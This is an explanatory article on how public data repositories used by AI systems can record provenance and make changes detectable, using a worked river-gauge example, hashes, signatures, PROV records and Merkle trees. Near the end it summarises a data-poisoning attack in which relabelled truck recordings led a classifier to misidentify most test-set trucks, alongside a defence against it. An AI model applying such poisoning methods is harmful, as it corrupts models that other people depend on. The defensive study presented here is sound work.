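# Provenance and integrity safeguards for public data repositories used by AI systems

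## Public data repositories and what can go wrong with their data

A public data repository is a service from which anyone can obtain datasets, such as government statistics, research measurements, text, images or recordings. Governments, universities, companies and charities run these repositories. For example, the United States government runs Data.gov, and the Wikimedia Foundation, a charity, runs Wikipedia. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train models on this data and build assistants that look it up while answering questions. Either way, an error in a repository can affect people who have never heard of it.

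Provenance safeguards record where data came from and who has handled it. Integrity safeguards make later changes detectable. Neither can establish that a measurement was correct when first recorded.

A dataset's publisher issues it, its host stores and serves it, and its consumer downloads it for use. A statistics office that serves files from its own website is both publisher and host. A laboratory that uploads its files to a commercial platform is only the publisher, and it depends on the host to deliver them unchanged.

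The company Hugging Face runs one such platform, the Hub, for open AI models and data. Its *Hub documentation* reports more than one million public datasets, and the counter on its *Datasets* page stood at 1,059,710. Hugging Face (2026) had reported just over 500,000 for 2025. No host can vouch for that many datasets by reading them, so publishers and consumers have to do much of the checking.

### Files, indexes, snapshots and live services

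In the simplest arrangement, the publisher uploads files to a host and every consumer downloads the same bytes. Ai2, a US research lab that publishes its training data as well as its models, works this way. In August Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling the lab's storage on the Hub, to nearly two petabytes (two million gigabytes). Hosted files can still change, and hosts differ in what they keep when that happens. Dataset repositories on the Hub run on Git, which records successive versions of a folder. Hugging Face also offers storage buckets, which have no version history, so a publisher who overwrites a file in a bucket leaves no earlier version there to compare it with.

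An index dataset contains web addresses and labels, and each user has to download the content separately. LAION-5B, a 2022 collection for training image models, consists of addresses and captions for more than five billion images. Two teams that download the images in different years will get different data under the same name, even if the index has not changed. Some pages will have disappeared, and some addresses will have passed to new owners, who can put whatever they like there.

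Wikipedia changes all day, so people who need a stable text use a snapshot, a copy of the collection as it stood at one time. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes snapshots regularly, and researchers can cite one to identify the text they used. A snapshot also preserves any vandalism that was on a page when the page was copied, even if a volunteer removed it from the live article minutes later.

A live statistical service answers queries instead of providing files. Statistics offices revise their figures as better information comes in, so a query for January's unemployment rate can correctly return one figure in March and another in June. Users can compare the two only if they saved the first answer, its date and the exact query.

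Some portals that appear to host datasets mainly catalogue them. Data.gov collects descriptions of datasets from federal agencies and, according to its *User Guide*, from non-federal bodies that supply theirs in a similar way. The portal's front page, *The Home of the U.S. Government's Open Data*, gave a total of 556,342 datasets at the end of August 2026. Agencies may have some discretion over what they list. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the OPEN Government Data Act defines data simply as "recorded information", while the White House budget office reads the act's term "data asset" more narrowly, as data that are structured and logically grouped. An entry may also stay in a catalogue after the agency has altered or removed the file it describes.

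### A river-gauge archive

In an invented example, a national water agency runs 1,000 river gauges and publishes one file of water levels per gauge each day. After 1,000 days, its archive holds 1,000,000 files, which the agency hosts itself. A university downloads the whole archive and keeps its own copy. A forecasting team trains a flood model on the million files, and a government chatbot for officials and the public consults the archive whenever someone asks how high a river was. The university's copy has a real counterpart in the *Public Data Project* at Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, which began by copying 311,000 datasets from Data.gov between November 2024 and January 2025.

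For example, the file for gauge 417 on day 600 might list the river's peak as 2.4 metres when it reached 4.2 metres and flooded a street. A clerk may have swapped the digits while tidying the record, an intruder may have altered the figure to hide the flood, or a faulty sensor may have sent the agency 2.4 to begin with. Someone who sees only the file cannot tell which of these happened.

### Training and grounding

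Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The forecasting team's program repeatedly reads a batch of files, predicts water levels, measures the error and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it. Once trained, the model does not use the files, so correcting the file for gauge 417 does not change it. Any effect the wrong peak had on the parameters remains until the team retrains the model on corrected data.

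The effect on the model depends on the error. One wrong value in a million files will usually make little difference, though it could matter more if it falls in the record of a large flood, because these are rare and the model has few examples to learn from. A fault that lowered every recorded peak at a hundred gauges would be much worse, because the model would underestimate floods on all those rivers.

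Security agencies worry about people who deliberately corrupt data, a practice known as data poisoning. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with five partner agencies, warns that a model learns how to make decisions from data, so anyone who can tamper with the data can steer those decisions. Developers often build new models on top of existing ones, and the guidance adds that inaccurate training data can compromise those later models too. Problems are harder to investigate when a team hasn't kept the data it used. Hugging Face's software, for example, can stream a dataset in pieces to a computer too small to hold it, which may leave the team with no local copy to re-examine if doubts arise.

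Grounding leaves the parameters alone. The assistant turns a user's question into a search, retrieves the file for gauge 417 on day 600, places its contents beside the question and writes an answer from both. If somebody changes the file from 4.2 to 2.4 at noon, a user who asks at one minute past noon gets 2.4. If the agency restores the file at two o'clock, the next answer is right again. (An assistant that searches a stored copy of the archive picks up both changes only when that copy refreshes.)

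The quick recovery makes the error harder to investigate. The wrong value was online for two hours and is now gone. Unless the agency or the assistant's operator kept a record of it, nobody can later explain the answers users got during that time.

### Provenance, integrity, authenticity and accuracy

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. The *provenance* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers the "origin, development, ownership, location, and changes" of a system and its data. Data can pass through several sources before someone uses it. *Data Provenance*, a guide from the US medical library network NNLM, gives the example of a molecular biologist who uses public databases, some of which draw on academic papers. For a river-gauge file, provenance would include the sensor, any unit conversions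 and any later corrections.

Integrity is the property that data has not changed since a stated point, except in recorded and authorised ways. One definition in NIST's *data integrity* entry names three possible points, covering unauthorised alteration "since it was created, transmitted, or stored". The choice of point matters because a file can be unchanged since a university stored it and still differ from what an agency originally issued. Accidents can compromise integrity as well as attacks. The *data integrity* entry in SNIA's storage-industry dictionary has a separate sense for unintended alteration through physical or logical events.

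Some official documents define integrity more broadly. The NSA guidance uses an intelligence-community definition in which integrity is partly the degree to which people can trust data because of its provenance. This is awkward in practice because a program can test whether bytes have changed but cannot test trust. IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces a more useful definition from an industrial standard. The definition's note limits integrity to the constancy of data values and excludes "the trustworthiness of the source of the values".

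Data is authentic if it comes from the party said to have published it, or, in the wording of NIST's *authenticity* entry, if it "originated from its purported source". Authentic data can still be inaccurate, meaning that it doesn't match the world. If the sensor at gauge 417 was faulty, the agency's file is still authentic, and may be intact with complete provenance, but it gives the wrong level for a river that stood at 4.2 metres. Conversely, an anonymous upload of retyped figures may have every level right but offer no way to confirm them.

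### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the slightest change to the file gives one that looks unrelated. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop added it begins ef537f25.

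Suppose the agency hashes each file on the day of publication, and a year later the university hashes its own copy. If the hashes match, the university can treat the files as identical, because this would be wrong only if two different files shared a hash. With 2^256 (about 10^77) possible hashes and about 5 × 10^11 pairs among a million files, the chance of any accidental match in the archive is around 4 × 10^-66. Whether someone can create a match deliberately depends on how well the method resists attack. In 2017, researchers produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older method that publishers should no longer rely on.

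In practice, the weak point in checking a file against a published hash is the source of the hash. If a repository lists its hashes on the same server as its files, an intruder who replaces a file can replace its hash too, and the altered file will pass the check. A hash also does not identify who produced the file, since anyone can compute one.

Digital signatures address this with two mathematically linked keys, a private key that the agency keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. To sign a file, the agency's software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature, a short code distributed with the file. The consumer's software then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file. The check fails if even one digit has been altered, and an intruder without the private key cannot make a new signature that passes. According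 to NIST's *digital signature* entry, signatures protect authenticity and integrity and prevent the signer from later denying the signature. They do not keep the contents secret, but public data does not need secrecy. The agency does not have to sign every file separately, because it can sign one list of hashes or the single value at the top of a Merkle tree, a structure that combines all the hashes.

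A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key approved exactly these bytes. The consumer still has to know whose key it is, so the NSA guidance encourages the use of certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for the link between a key and its owner. The guidance also recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, which ties the new value to a person. However, a thief who has the private key can sign anything, and the agency that owns the key can sign an incorrect value such as 2.4 in good faith.

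Signatures can also become less secure over time. Each method depends on a mathematical problem that nobody can solve quickly, and a powerful quantum computer could solve the problems behind several methods now in use. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's approach to replacing them. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave another reason to move quickly on 5 December 2026, when they announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

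The NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reported that the agency did not specify which cryptographic systems were affected. A publisher therefore cannot rule out that its own signature method is among them. Post-quantum standards are the sensible choice now for an archive that people may want to verify in twenty years, because once forgers can break a signature method, its signatures no longer distinguish old genuine files from new fakes.

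### Six failures and the checks that reveal them

| Failure | In the river-gauge archive | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental corruption | A disk fault scrambles part of a file | A hash from before the fault |
| Unannounced edit | The agency changes 4.2 to 2.4 and tells nobody | An earlier hash or an independent copy |
| Deletion | Ninety days of files from one gauge disappear | An earlier list of all files, or an independent copy |
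| Replaced content | An intruder puts a different file under the same name | The publisher's signature, or a hash from before the swap |
| Data false from the start | A faulty sensor reports 2.4 and the agency publishes it | Evidence from outside the file, such as neighbouring gauges |
| Forged origin | A stranger publishes invented levels in the agency's name | A signature check with the agency's real public key |

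Signatures do not reveal when an agency edits its own data without announcing it. The agency signs the new version as it signed the old one, so both signatures are valid, and only someone who kept the earlier file or its hash can detect the change. This is one reason libraries copy federal data instead of relying on the agencies' websites.

Checking each file against its hash will not reveal a deletion, because the remaining files still match. To detect one, the consumer needs a complete earlier list of files. A total is a poor substitute because it depends on how items are counted. In January 2026, Data.gov's catalogue listed 391,139 datasets, while a trial version of its replacement listed 511,462. The older catalogue counted each collection as a single item.

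Someone who forges a dataset's origin can supply hashes that match the files and a signature that verifies against the accompanying public key. To detect the forgery, the consumer has to get the agency's public key through a channel the forger does not control.

Data that was false from the start is best checked against other evidence. A river gauge reading, for example, can be compared with rainfall records, levels upstream and downstream, or a photograph of the flooded street. Such comparisons are rarely conclusive, because a gauge that disagrees with its neighbours may be broken or may have recorded a local flood.

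## Recording where a dataset came from

Anyone who doubts the 2.4-metre peak for gauge 417 has to trace the figure back to an instrument, a time and a person. The agency can make that possible by recording seven things about every file:

- the source, down to the gauge, its position and the serial number of its sensor
- the collector, whether agency staff or a contractor
- the times of the readings, with the time zone
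- the method, such as a pressure sensor that reports every 15 minutes
- the licence, which sets what other people may do with the file
- every transformation between the sensor and the published file, with the version of the code that performed it
- the person who answers for the file, and how to reach them

The code version matters because a script can keep its name while its contents change. If release 1.2 of a conversion script rounded peaks down and release 1.3 did not, a consumer who knows only the script's name cannot tell which files have the error.

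AI developers often need more than this. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) adds the uses creators consented to, any personal information in the data, and a log of who edited the provenance record. Water levels raise few privacy questions, but the log is worth keeping for any dataset because a publisher can change the provenance record without notice as easily as the file it describes.

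### The W3C PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general model for recording provenance. *PROV-DM* (2013) describes it using entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity, such as a measurement or a conversion, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a running program.

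An entity has fixed aspects, so a corrected file is a new entity even if it keeps its old name and web address. The publisher links the new file to the old one as a revision. If the publisher instead treats "the file at this address" as a single entity through several corrections, readers cannot tell which version a statement is about.

The model also separates use from derivation. A program can open a file that has no effect on its output. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. Software that logs every file a program opens therefore records use reliably, but somebody still has to decide which inputs affected the output.

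### A record for gauge 417

Suppose the sensor at gauge 417 reports in feet and the agency publishes in metres. On day 600 the river peaks at 13.78 feet, and a script multiplies each reading by 0.3048. In PROV-N, W3C's notation for human readers, the agency could write:

```
entity(ex:raw-417-600, [ex:unit="ft", ex:peak="13.78"])
entity(ex:level-417-600, [ex:unit="m", ex:peak="4.20",
       ex:licence="CC-BY-4.0"])
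entity(ex:feet-to-metres, [prov:type='prov:Plan', ex:version="1.3"])

agent(ex:sensor-417)
agent(ex:a-lind, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(ex:water-agency, [prov:type='prov:Organization'])

activity(ex:measure, 2026-03-14T00:00:00, 2026-03-14T23:59:00,
         [ex:method="pressure sensor, every 15 minutes"])
activity(ex:convert, 2026-03-15T00:10:00, 2026-03-15T00:10:02)

wasAssociatedWith(ex:measure, ex:sensor-417, -)
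wasGeneratedBy(ex:raw-417-600, ex:measure, 2026-03-14T23:59:00)
used(ex:convert, ex:raw-417-600, 2026-03-15T00:10:00)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:level-417-600, ex:convert, 2026-03-15T00:10:02)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:level-417-600, ex:raw-417-600)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:convert, ex:a-lind, ex:feet-to-metres)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:a-lind, ex:water-agency, ex:convert)
```

The prefix "ex:" marks names that the agency chose, and a lone hyphen marks an omitted item. The first block lists the raw file, the published file and the script. W3C calls the script a plan, meaning a set of steps that an agent intends to follow. The last block records that the sensor took the readings, that the conversion used the raw file and produced the published one, and that A. Lind ran version 1.3 of the script on the agency's behalf.

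With this record and the raw file, a consumer can check that 13.78 × 0.3048 is 4.20. A published peak of 1.28 would suggest that someone ran the conversion twice. If the published peak is 2.40 and the raw file has 13.78, the error arose during or after the conversion, and a clerk or an intruder becomes a likely cause. If the raw file has 7.87, which converts to 2.40, the sensor becomes a more likely cause. These checks require the agency to keep its raw files. The agency should also add each file's hash to the record, which could otherwise describe any file with the right name.

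Software can check some of this automatically. A companion W3C specification defines when a record forms a consistent history, so a program could reject a record in which the conversion used the raw file before the sensor had produced it. The program would still accept a record that named an invented sensor, provided the timestamps were consistent.

Two parties may describe the same file differently. PROV lets each put its statements in a bundle, a named set whose own provenance can be recorded. The university can then publish its account of the download beside the agency's account of the conversion, and readers can see who wrote which. Moreau explains in *A Canonical Form for PROV Documents* that a signature on the record lets readers confirm who wrote it and that it has not been altered.

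### Formats that publishers use

PROV describes histories of any kind, so it has no standard field for a licence or a known flaw. Several other formats have fields made for datasets, and they differ most in how much a program can check.

| Format | What it records | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for datasets | Written answers on motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance | Whether an answer is present |
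| Croissant 1.1 | Creator, licence, files, hashes and data structure, with optional lineage and terms of use | Required fields, and files against their hashes |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Source, lineage, rights, privacy, age, type, intended use and restrictions | Structure, against the schemas of a 2026 draft |
| SPDX 3.0.1 dataset profile | Names, versions, sources and licences of datasets in a software inventory | One declared and one concluded licence per dataset |
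| CycloneDX | Datasets as components in an inventory, with their owners and any sensitive content | Structure, against a published schema |

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, a standard set of questions that a dataset's creator answers in prose. A datasheet is the best place to explain, for example, that river gauge 417 sits just below a weir and reads low when the gates are shut. No program can check whether such an explanation is right, or even whether it answers the question.

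Croissant, a format from the AI industry and research consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset in structured text that software can read. The *Croissant Format Specification*, published on 29 January 2026, requires a name, description, licence, web address, creator, publication date and list of files. Version 1.1 adds guidance on using PROV terms to record the lineage of a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. For example, a publisher of labelled photographs can name the person who chose each label. Lineage remains optional, so a file can meet every requirement without recording how the data came about.

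The format also suits the river-gauge archive because it allows for files that are still changing. MLCommons strongly recommends a hash for each file in a versioned dataset but advises against one for a file that is still changing. The agency would mark its archive as live and leave each day's files without hashes until the day is over. Adding new daily files would not change the dataset's version number, but a later correction to day 600 should, because it changes existing data.

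The standards from the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, focus more on buying data and clearing it for use. Nineteen members, including IBM, Pfizer and Walmart, wrote version 1.0.0, which Cybersecurity Dive dates to July 2024. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from a guide to recording provenance with Git, lists 22 fields: eight on the source, six on provenance and eight on use. In *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, Bobbit explains the broader areas they cover, including the legal right to use the data, the security it needs and prohibited uses.

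The standards body OASIS has taken over this work. In OASIS's *Call for Participation* (2025), the committee's founders planned first drafts by mid-2025 and a finished standard late that year. The committee's draft for comment, announced in OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026), is dated 7 May 2026. The founders also cite an IBM test in which the standards cut the time needed to clear data for use by 58% for outside data and 62% for IBM's own. IBM helped to write the standards, so an independent test would be more persuasive.

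SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for software bills of materials, which list the components of a program. SPDX now also describes datasets, including their versions, sources and licences. The conformance rules in its *Dataset* profile cover only licences. They require each dataset to have exactly one declared licence, which is the one attached to the data, and exactly one concluded licence, which is the one the record's compiler believes applies. If the two differ, the dataset may be mislabelled. A draft ISO standard includes the dataset profile. CycloneDX also covers AI models, and is most useful for listing everything that went into a product.

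Croissant with the optional lineage fields filled in is the strongest choice for a public archive, because AI developers' tools already load it and a program can check its hashes against the files. A datasheet should accompany it for anything that needs a paragraph of explanation.

### How many public datasets have a record

MLCommons (2026) counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata when it announced version 1.1 in February. The Open Data Institute (ODI) puts the number at more than 800,000 on Hugging Face alone, which would be most of the datasets there.

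These totals are a poor guide to how many datasets have recorded provenance. A host can generate a Croissant file automatically from a dataset's existing description page, and the file doesn't have to include lineage. Most of the 700,000 files counted in February probably followed the earlier version, because version 1.1, which added provenance features, was only weeks old. Neither organisation reports how many files trace data back to a source.

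Other metadata fields suggest that uploaders leave a lot out. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covers 554,300 datasets on the Hub. All of them had a creation time and a date of last change, which the platform records itself. Only 12.9% had a task category and 10.2% a language, which uploaders normally supply. People who don't state a dataset's language are unlikely to have documented its cleaning scripts.

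In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025, first released in 2023) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets for information that a datasheet should contain. They took 25 datasets each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository. Of these pages, 95% described earlier uses of the data, but only 53% explained how the creators collected it, 39% how they processed it and 19% over what period they collected it. No page explained what happened to older versions.

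Those percentages are now out of date, but the study's finding that publishers tend to supply what a host's form asks for probably still holds. All 50 pages on OpenML and UC Irvine gave a licence or terms of use, compared with 12 of the 25 on Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues attribute such gaps largely to the hosts' forms.

NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, now uses its submission rules in the same way. Its dataset track already required a Croissant file. For 2026, the file must also cover matters such as limitations, possible biases and intended use (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). The organisers provide an editor and a validator, and reviewers see a flag on submissions that lack the information.

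Developers who publish models often leave out information about the dataset. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 39% of the bills of materials generated for models on the platform included dataset information. The share was 65% for models that cited a research paper and 35% for the rest.

### Missing and wrong licences

The best-known audit of dataset licences dates from 2023, so its figures are also historical. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), a group of AI and legal experts with the same name examined 44 collections containing 1,858 text datasets. The group chose popular datasets that developers use for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Annotators, with some help from software, traced each dataset's sources, creators and licence.

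Licence information was missing in more than 70% of cases and wrong in more than 50%, according to MIT Sloan's *Bringing transparency to the data used to train artificial intelligence*. Some of the wrong labels were more permissive than the creators intended, which could lead a company to build a product on data it had no right to use. The research group reduced the share of datasets with no specified licence to 30%. It also released the Data Provenance Explorer, which lets developers filter datasets by licence and summarise each one's origins.

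*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether datasets labelled with permissive licences include the documents those licences require. The audit traced datasets on Hugging Face into models and then into applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It covered 1,015 datasets labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. These three common licences allow almost any use, provided that anyone who passes the material on includes the licence text and the copyright notice.

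A scanner that recognises licence texts found a full licence text in only 3.5% of the datasets, and 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. The team kept only models that had at least one "like" or a descendant with one, and applications with at least one star. The sample therefore favours popular material, and obscure datasets may well include licence texts and copyright notices even less often.

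A missing licence text is a less serious fault than a wrong licence label, because a publisher who selects "MIT" from a menu probably intends to grant that licence. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the permission is still legally uncertain, because the conditions are in the text. They also found that only 27.59% of models kept the notice of a properly documented dataset. That percentage is based on only about 23 datasets (2.3% of 1,015), but it fits a wider pattern in which details are lost at each step away from the source.

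### Why separate tools fall short

Longpre and colleagues blame much of this on tools that work in isolation. For example, a photographer's camera may attach a signed record of origin to her picture of the flooded street by gauge 417, using C2PA, an industry standard for images and other media. She may also use a robots.txt file on her website to ask automated crawlers to stay away from certain pages. A researcher who collects flood photographs may write a careful datasheet for the collection. A developer who downloads the collection gets the datasheet, but may have no way to find the photographer's request or match it to her picture.

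Longpre and colleagues see a different weakness in each tool. C2PA records can be verified cryptographically, but they mostly cover single items and are hard to extend to compilations. Website owners can use robots.txt to refuse crawlers but not to allow only non-commercial use, and crawlers can ignore it. Datasheets contain far more detail, but there is less assurance that it is accurate. Libraries of datasets involve similar trade-offs. Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages, has accurate but sparse records. The Data Provenance Initiative has detailed records but covers few datasets, because experts have to write them.

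The paper sets out what a combined system would need, but does not propose another standard. The system should handle any kind of data and accept new fields. Programs should be able to search and merge its records, people should be able to verify them or judge their reliability, and the original sources should still get credit after a dataset is repackaged.

With Croissant 1.1, one file can hold hashes, PROV lineage and machine-readable terms of use, and a program can follow the lineage from a compilation to its sources. ODI reports that portals running CKAN, software for open-data catalogues, can publish the same lineage. The Data & Trust Alliance has mapped its fields to parts of PROV, which should make translation between formats easier. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) draws on a draft standard from September 2025 that has templates for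 both datasets and models.

Verification has progressed much less. A program can confirm that a licence field contains a known licence, but not that the person who filled it in had the right to grant it. Companies also have an incentive to withhold information, because disclosing their training data may invite lawsuits, as Longpre and colleagues point out. A better file format does not change that incentive, though legal duties to document data might. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a poor standard could burden small developers and create false confidence.

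### How records go wrong

Some provenance records are estimates made after the fact. If the agency replaced half its sensors around day 400 and nobody noted the dates, an analyst might later infer them from small jumps in the readings. Even a good estimate should carry a label that distinguishes it from a note made on the day. Reconstruction can be hard. In the Data Provenance Initiative's work, almost a third of the datasets still had no specified licence after experts had searched for one.

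Merging datasets can destroy sound provenance records. A researcher might combine the river archive with four other collections in one table and describe it as "compiled from public sources". When the agency later corrects day 600 for gauge 417, nobody can find the affected row. If one of the five collections forbids commercial use, a single permissive label on the table hides the restriction. Longpre and colleagues consider the problem especially severe in collections that combine hundreds of datasets. The researcher can prevent it with little work by adding a column that gives the source file and version for every row, and by keeping the original records alongside the table.

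People also copy records without checking them. A publisher may reuse last year's datasheet for this year's data, or a host may turn an inaccurate description page into a Croissant file with the same errors. Even the opening example in MLCommons' specification contains an error. Its fields for SHA-256 hashes hold values of 32 characters instead of 64, which matches the length of hashes from MD5, an older method. A validator that only checks whether the field contains text would accept those values, while one that compared them with the downloaded files would report an error.

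Finally, a record can be fabricated. A forger can invent a sensor, a hydrologist and a conversion script as easily as the water levels, and a signature would show only who vouched for the record. Fabrications are easier to expose when a record makes claims that outsiders can test. An investigator can compare a sensor's serial number, a script version or a raw file with something outside the record, but can't check a phrase as vague as "collected from public sources".

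### Automatic and manual records

Software records the mechanical steps better than people do. When the conversion runs, the program can save the time, the hashes of the input and output, the script version and the account that started it. It does this for all thousand gauges every night, which no employee would do, and without relying on anyone's memory. OpenLineage, an open framework, gives data-processing tools a common format for these records. The OASIS committee also plans guidance on automatic tagging, reasoning that it lowers costs for data providers.

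Automatic records are also more accurate than manual ones. A person might write "converted with version 1.3" because that was the plan, without knowing that the server was still running version 1.2. A program that saves the hash of the script as it runs makes this mistake less likely.

Software records only what passes through it, so someone has to write down other relevant details, preferably on the day. For example, a contractor may move a sensor 20 metres downstream, floating debris may make the readings unreliable for a week, or a landowner may allow access on condition that the agency keeps the exact site private. A faulty program can also repeat one mistake across a million records, so staff should compare a sample with the raw files.

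The agency should therefore let its software write the PROV record and have a named hydrologist add field notes and approve each batch before publication. A clerk could still bypass both steps by opening a finished file in a spreadsheet and retyping the peak. The agency can prevent this by publishing only files produced by the recorded process, so the clerk has to enter the correction there and give a reason.

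## Publishing a dataset with hashes, signatures and logs

Once the hydrologist has approved a day's files, the agency can publish them so that outsiders can detect later changes. It fixes the file format, hashes each file and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest, has it timestamped, enters it in a public log and gives consumers the key they need to check the signature. An agency can stop partway through these steps, but it should know which attacks are still possible if it does.

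### File format and hashes

A hash is computed from a file's bytes, and the same data can be written as different bytes. A file that records a river's level as 4.2 has a different hash from one that records it as 4.20. Differences in line endings, column order or text encoding also change the hash. Compression can too, because the gzip format has a field for a file's modification time, so two compressed copies of identical data may differ.

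The agency should choose one format, such as plain text with two decimal places and times in UTC, and never re-export a published file. Skipping this step causes false alarms, and people who get one every week stop investigating, which indirectly helps an attacker.

A laptop can hash the million files in minutes. A gauge that reports every 15 minutes produces 96 readings a day, or roughly 3 kilobytes of text, so the files total about 3 gigabytes.

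*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, a 2021 Microsoft Research paper by Stokes, England and Kane, proposes hashing very large files in chunks, which a consumer can check in parallel. Chunk sizes are hard to choose if the consumer wants to check data during training, because training programs read data in batches and developers often settle on a batch size only after experimenting. The publisher would need a separate set of hashes for every batch size the developers might try.

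Hashes on their own catch disk faults and broken downloads, but not an intruder who replaces a file and its hash together.

### The manifest

A manifest lists every file in a dataset with its hash, so a consumer can detect missing files, extra files and files that have swapped names. If the agency instead put each hash in a small file beside the data, an intruder could delete a data file and its hash without anyone noticing. The manifest should also cover the provenance records, the licence and the datasheet.

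Stokes and colleagues store the manifest in a separate file when adding fields to the data file could break existing training code. The manifest for training.csv, for example, is named training.csv.man and kept in the same folder.

An intruder who controls the server can still edit the manifest to match an altered file, so the consumer also needs either a signature or an earlier copy of the manifest from another source.

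### Merkle trees

A manifest of a million files takes up about 100 megabytes, at roughly 100 bytes a line. A consumer who wants one day's levels from one gauge would have to download the whole manifest to check a 3-kilobyte file. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, lets the consumer check the file with much less data.

The publisher hashes each line of the manifest, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one value is left:

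```
leaf:  N(0, i)   = H(00 || m_i)
node:  N(k+1, j) = H(01 || N(k, 2j) || N(k, 2j+1))
root:  R         = N(d, 0),  where d = log2(n), rounded up
```

H is SHA-256, m_i is line i of the manifest (counting from zero), n is the number of files, and || joins two byte strings. The bytes 00 and 01 distinguish leaves from internal nodes, so nobody can pass off a pair of joined hashes as a manifest line. If n is not a power of two, the publisher fills the empty leaf positions with a fixed value.

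A tree with 19 levels above its leaves can hold 2^19 = 524,288 files, which is too few for the river archive. A tree with 20 levels can hold 1,048,576. If the agency sorts its files by day and then by gauge, the file for gauge 417 on day 600 is at position 599 × 1,000 + 416 = 599,416.

To prove that this file belongs to the archive, the agency supplies 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. The first is the leaf hash of the file's neighbour, gauge 418. The second covers gauges 419 and 420, the third covers gauges 421 to 424, and each later hash covers twice as many places as the one before. The last covers the first 524,288 files in the archive. The consumer starts from the file's own line in the manifest, combines it with each supplied hash in turn and compares the result with the root.

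If somebody changes the peak in that file from 4.20 to 2.40, the file's hash changes, and with it the file's line in the manifest. The change then passes up the tree:

```
m_599416        changes
N(0, 599416)    changes
N(1, 299708)    changes
N(2, 149854)    changes
  ...
N(19, 1)        changes
N(20, 0) = R    changes
```

Only 21 of the more than two million values in the tree differ, but one of them is the root. To keep the old root, the intruder would have to find a second input with the same SHA-256 hash somewhere along this path, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

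Sorting by day also puts new files at the end, so the agency can reuse most of yesterday's tree. The tree has room for 48 more days. On the 49th it needs another level, which makes proofs 32 bytes longer.

The agency should publish the full manifest as well as the root, because a proof about one file cannot show that another is missing. The tree also does not stop an intruder from rebuilding everything and publishing a new root.

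### A Merkle tree for training data

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) used a Merkle tree to protect the training data of a model that identifies vehicles from street recordings. Dahme first demonstrated an attack on the labels. Relabelling 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as cars caused the model to mistake an average of 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars over three runs. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, because trucks make up less than 3% of the recordings. The 48 relabelled recordings were about a quarter of the trucks in the training set, so the same attack on a more common vehicle would probably need many more false labels.

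Each leaf in Dahme's tree covers four things:

```
leaf_i = SHA-256(id_i || label_i || audio_hash_i || features_hash_i)
```

The features are numbers that a program computes from the sound. The formula must include the label because the attack doesn't change the recordings. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data, and stops if it differs from the signed root. Anyone who copies the formula should give the identifier and the label fixed lengths. Otherwise, identifier 12 with label 3 and identifier 1 with label 23 would both produce 123.

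Dahme builds the tree after computing the features, so a label falsified earlier would still go into a valid root. In the full design, every stage of the pipeline signs its output, which leaves an attacker fewer places to interfere. This does not protect against a dishonest annotator at the first stage, whose false labels would carry a genuine signature.

### Signing and timestamping

The agency can now write a short release record that contains the dataset's name, a version number, the number of files, the Merkle root and the hash of the previous release record. One signature on this record protects all one million files, provided the private key is kept on a different machine from the web server.

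An intruder on the web server can still serve an old release. Suppose release 950 corrected gauge 417's peak from 2.40 to 4.20. An intruder who prefers the lower figure could put release 949 back on the server with its genuine signature. The consumer will notice only if they remember that release 950 existed or if the record has an expiry date that has passed.

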